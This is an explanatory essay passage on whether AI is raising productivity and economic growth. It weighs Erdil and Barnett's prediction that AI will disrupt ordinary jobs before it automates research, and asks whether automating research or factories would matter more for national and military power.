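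US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and by roughly 2.5 percent more recently, according to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Analysts disagree about the cause. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the optimistic view that companies had finished the costly early stage of adopting AI and were starting to benefit. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment.

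Individual workers and firms show larger effects. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, compared this with the 1980s, when computers spread without a visible rise in productivity growth. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, described one of the most dramatic announcements, in which the payments company Block said AI would let it cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. A company may have other reasons for such a cut, and a cut at one firm can't establish a national trend.

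Erdil and Barnett predicted that waves of disruption in ordinary jobs would come before AI brought dramatic scientific progress, but AI has already brought dramatic progress in mathematics. However, their prediction concerned the full automation of research, which has not happened. AI agents at OpenAI still did little high-level planning, and laboratory sciences still needed people to carry out experiments. Programming is also an ordinary job for millions of people, so AI's success at it supports both sides.

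The prediction would clearly fail if AI ran whole research programmes while most office workers kept their jobs, and would succeed if AI displaced a large part of the workforce while people still directed research. Small effects on GDP aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. Trammell and Korinek point out that a transformation starting in research would show few early signs in economic statistics. This also makes it hard to test whether a transformation would start there until it happens.

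### A small share of growth and a large share of power

Some critics accept that broad automation will add more to GDP but think automating research will matter more for national power. A country that automated research only in AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons could gain more influence over its rivals than one that automated shops, offices and restaurants. Competition between countries might then push governments to prioritize these research fields, even if that left consumers somewhat worse off.

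Weak links strengthen this argument. Output depends on every important task, which slows the benefits of AI but also lets an attacker disrupt output by breaking just one task. In the paper that shares its title with his slides, Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Software might be only 2 percent of GDP, but its failure could stop much of the rest.

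This reply counts against Erdil and Barnett's advice to follow AI's progress at ordinary work more closely than its progress at research, because the skills that earn the most money are a poor guide to which systems could do the most damage or give one government an advantage over another. It doesn't affect their essay's main claim, which is about economic value.

But military power also depends on production. A better drone design is of limited use to a country that can build only a few hundred drones, and American shipyards contributed to victory in the Second World War largely by building many ships. Research could decide a software conflict lasting only days, but in a long war between industrial powers, the side that had automated its factories might well defeat the side with better laboratories.
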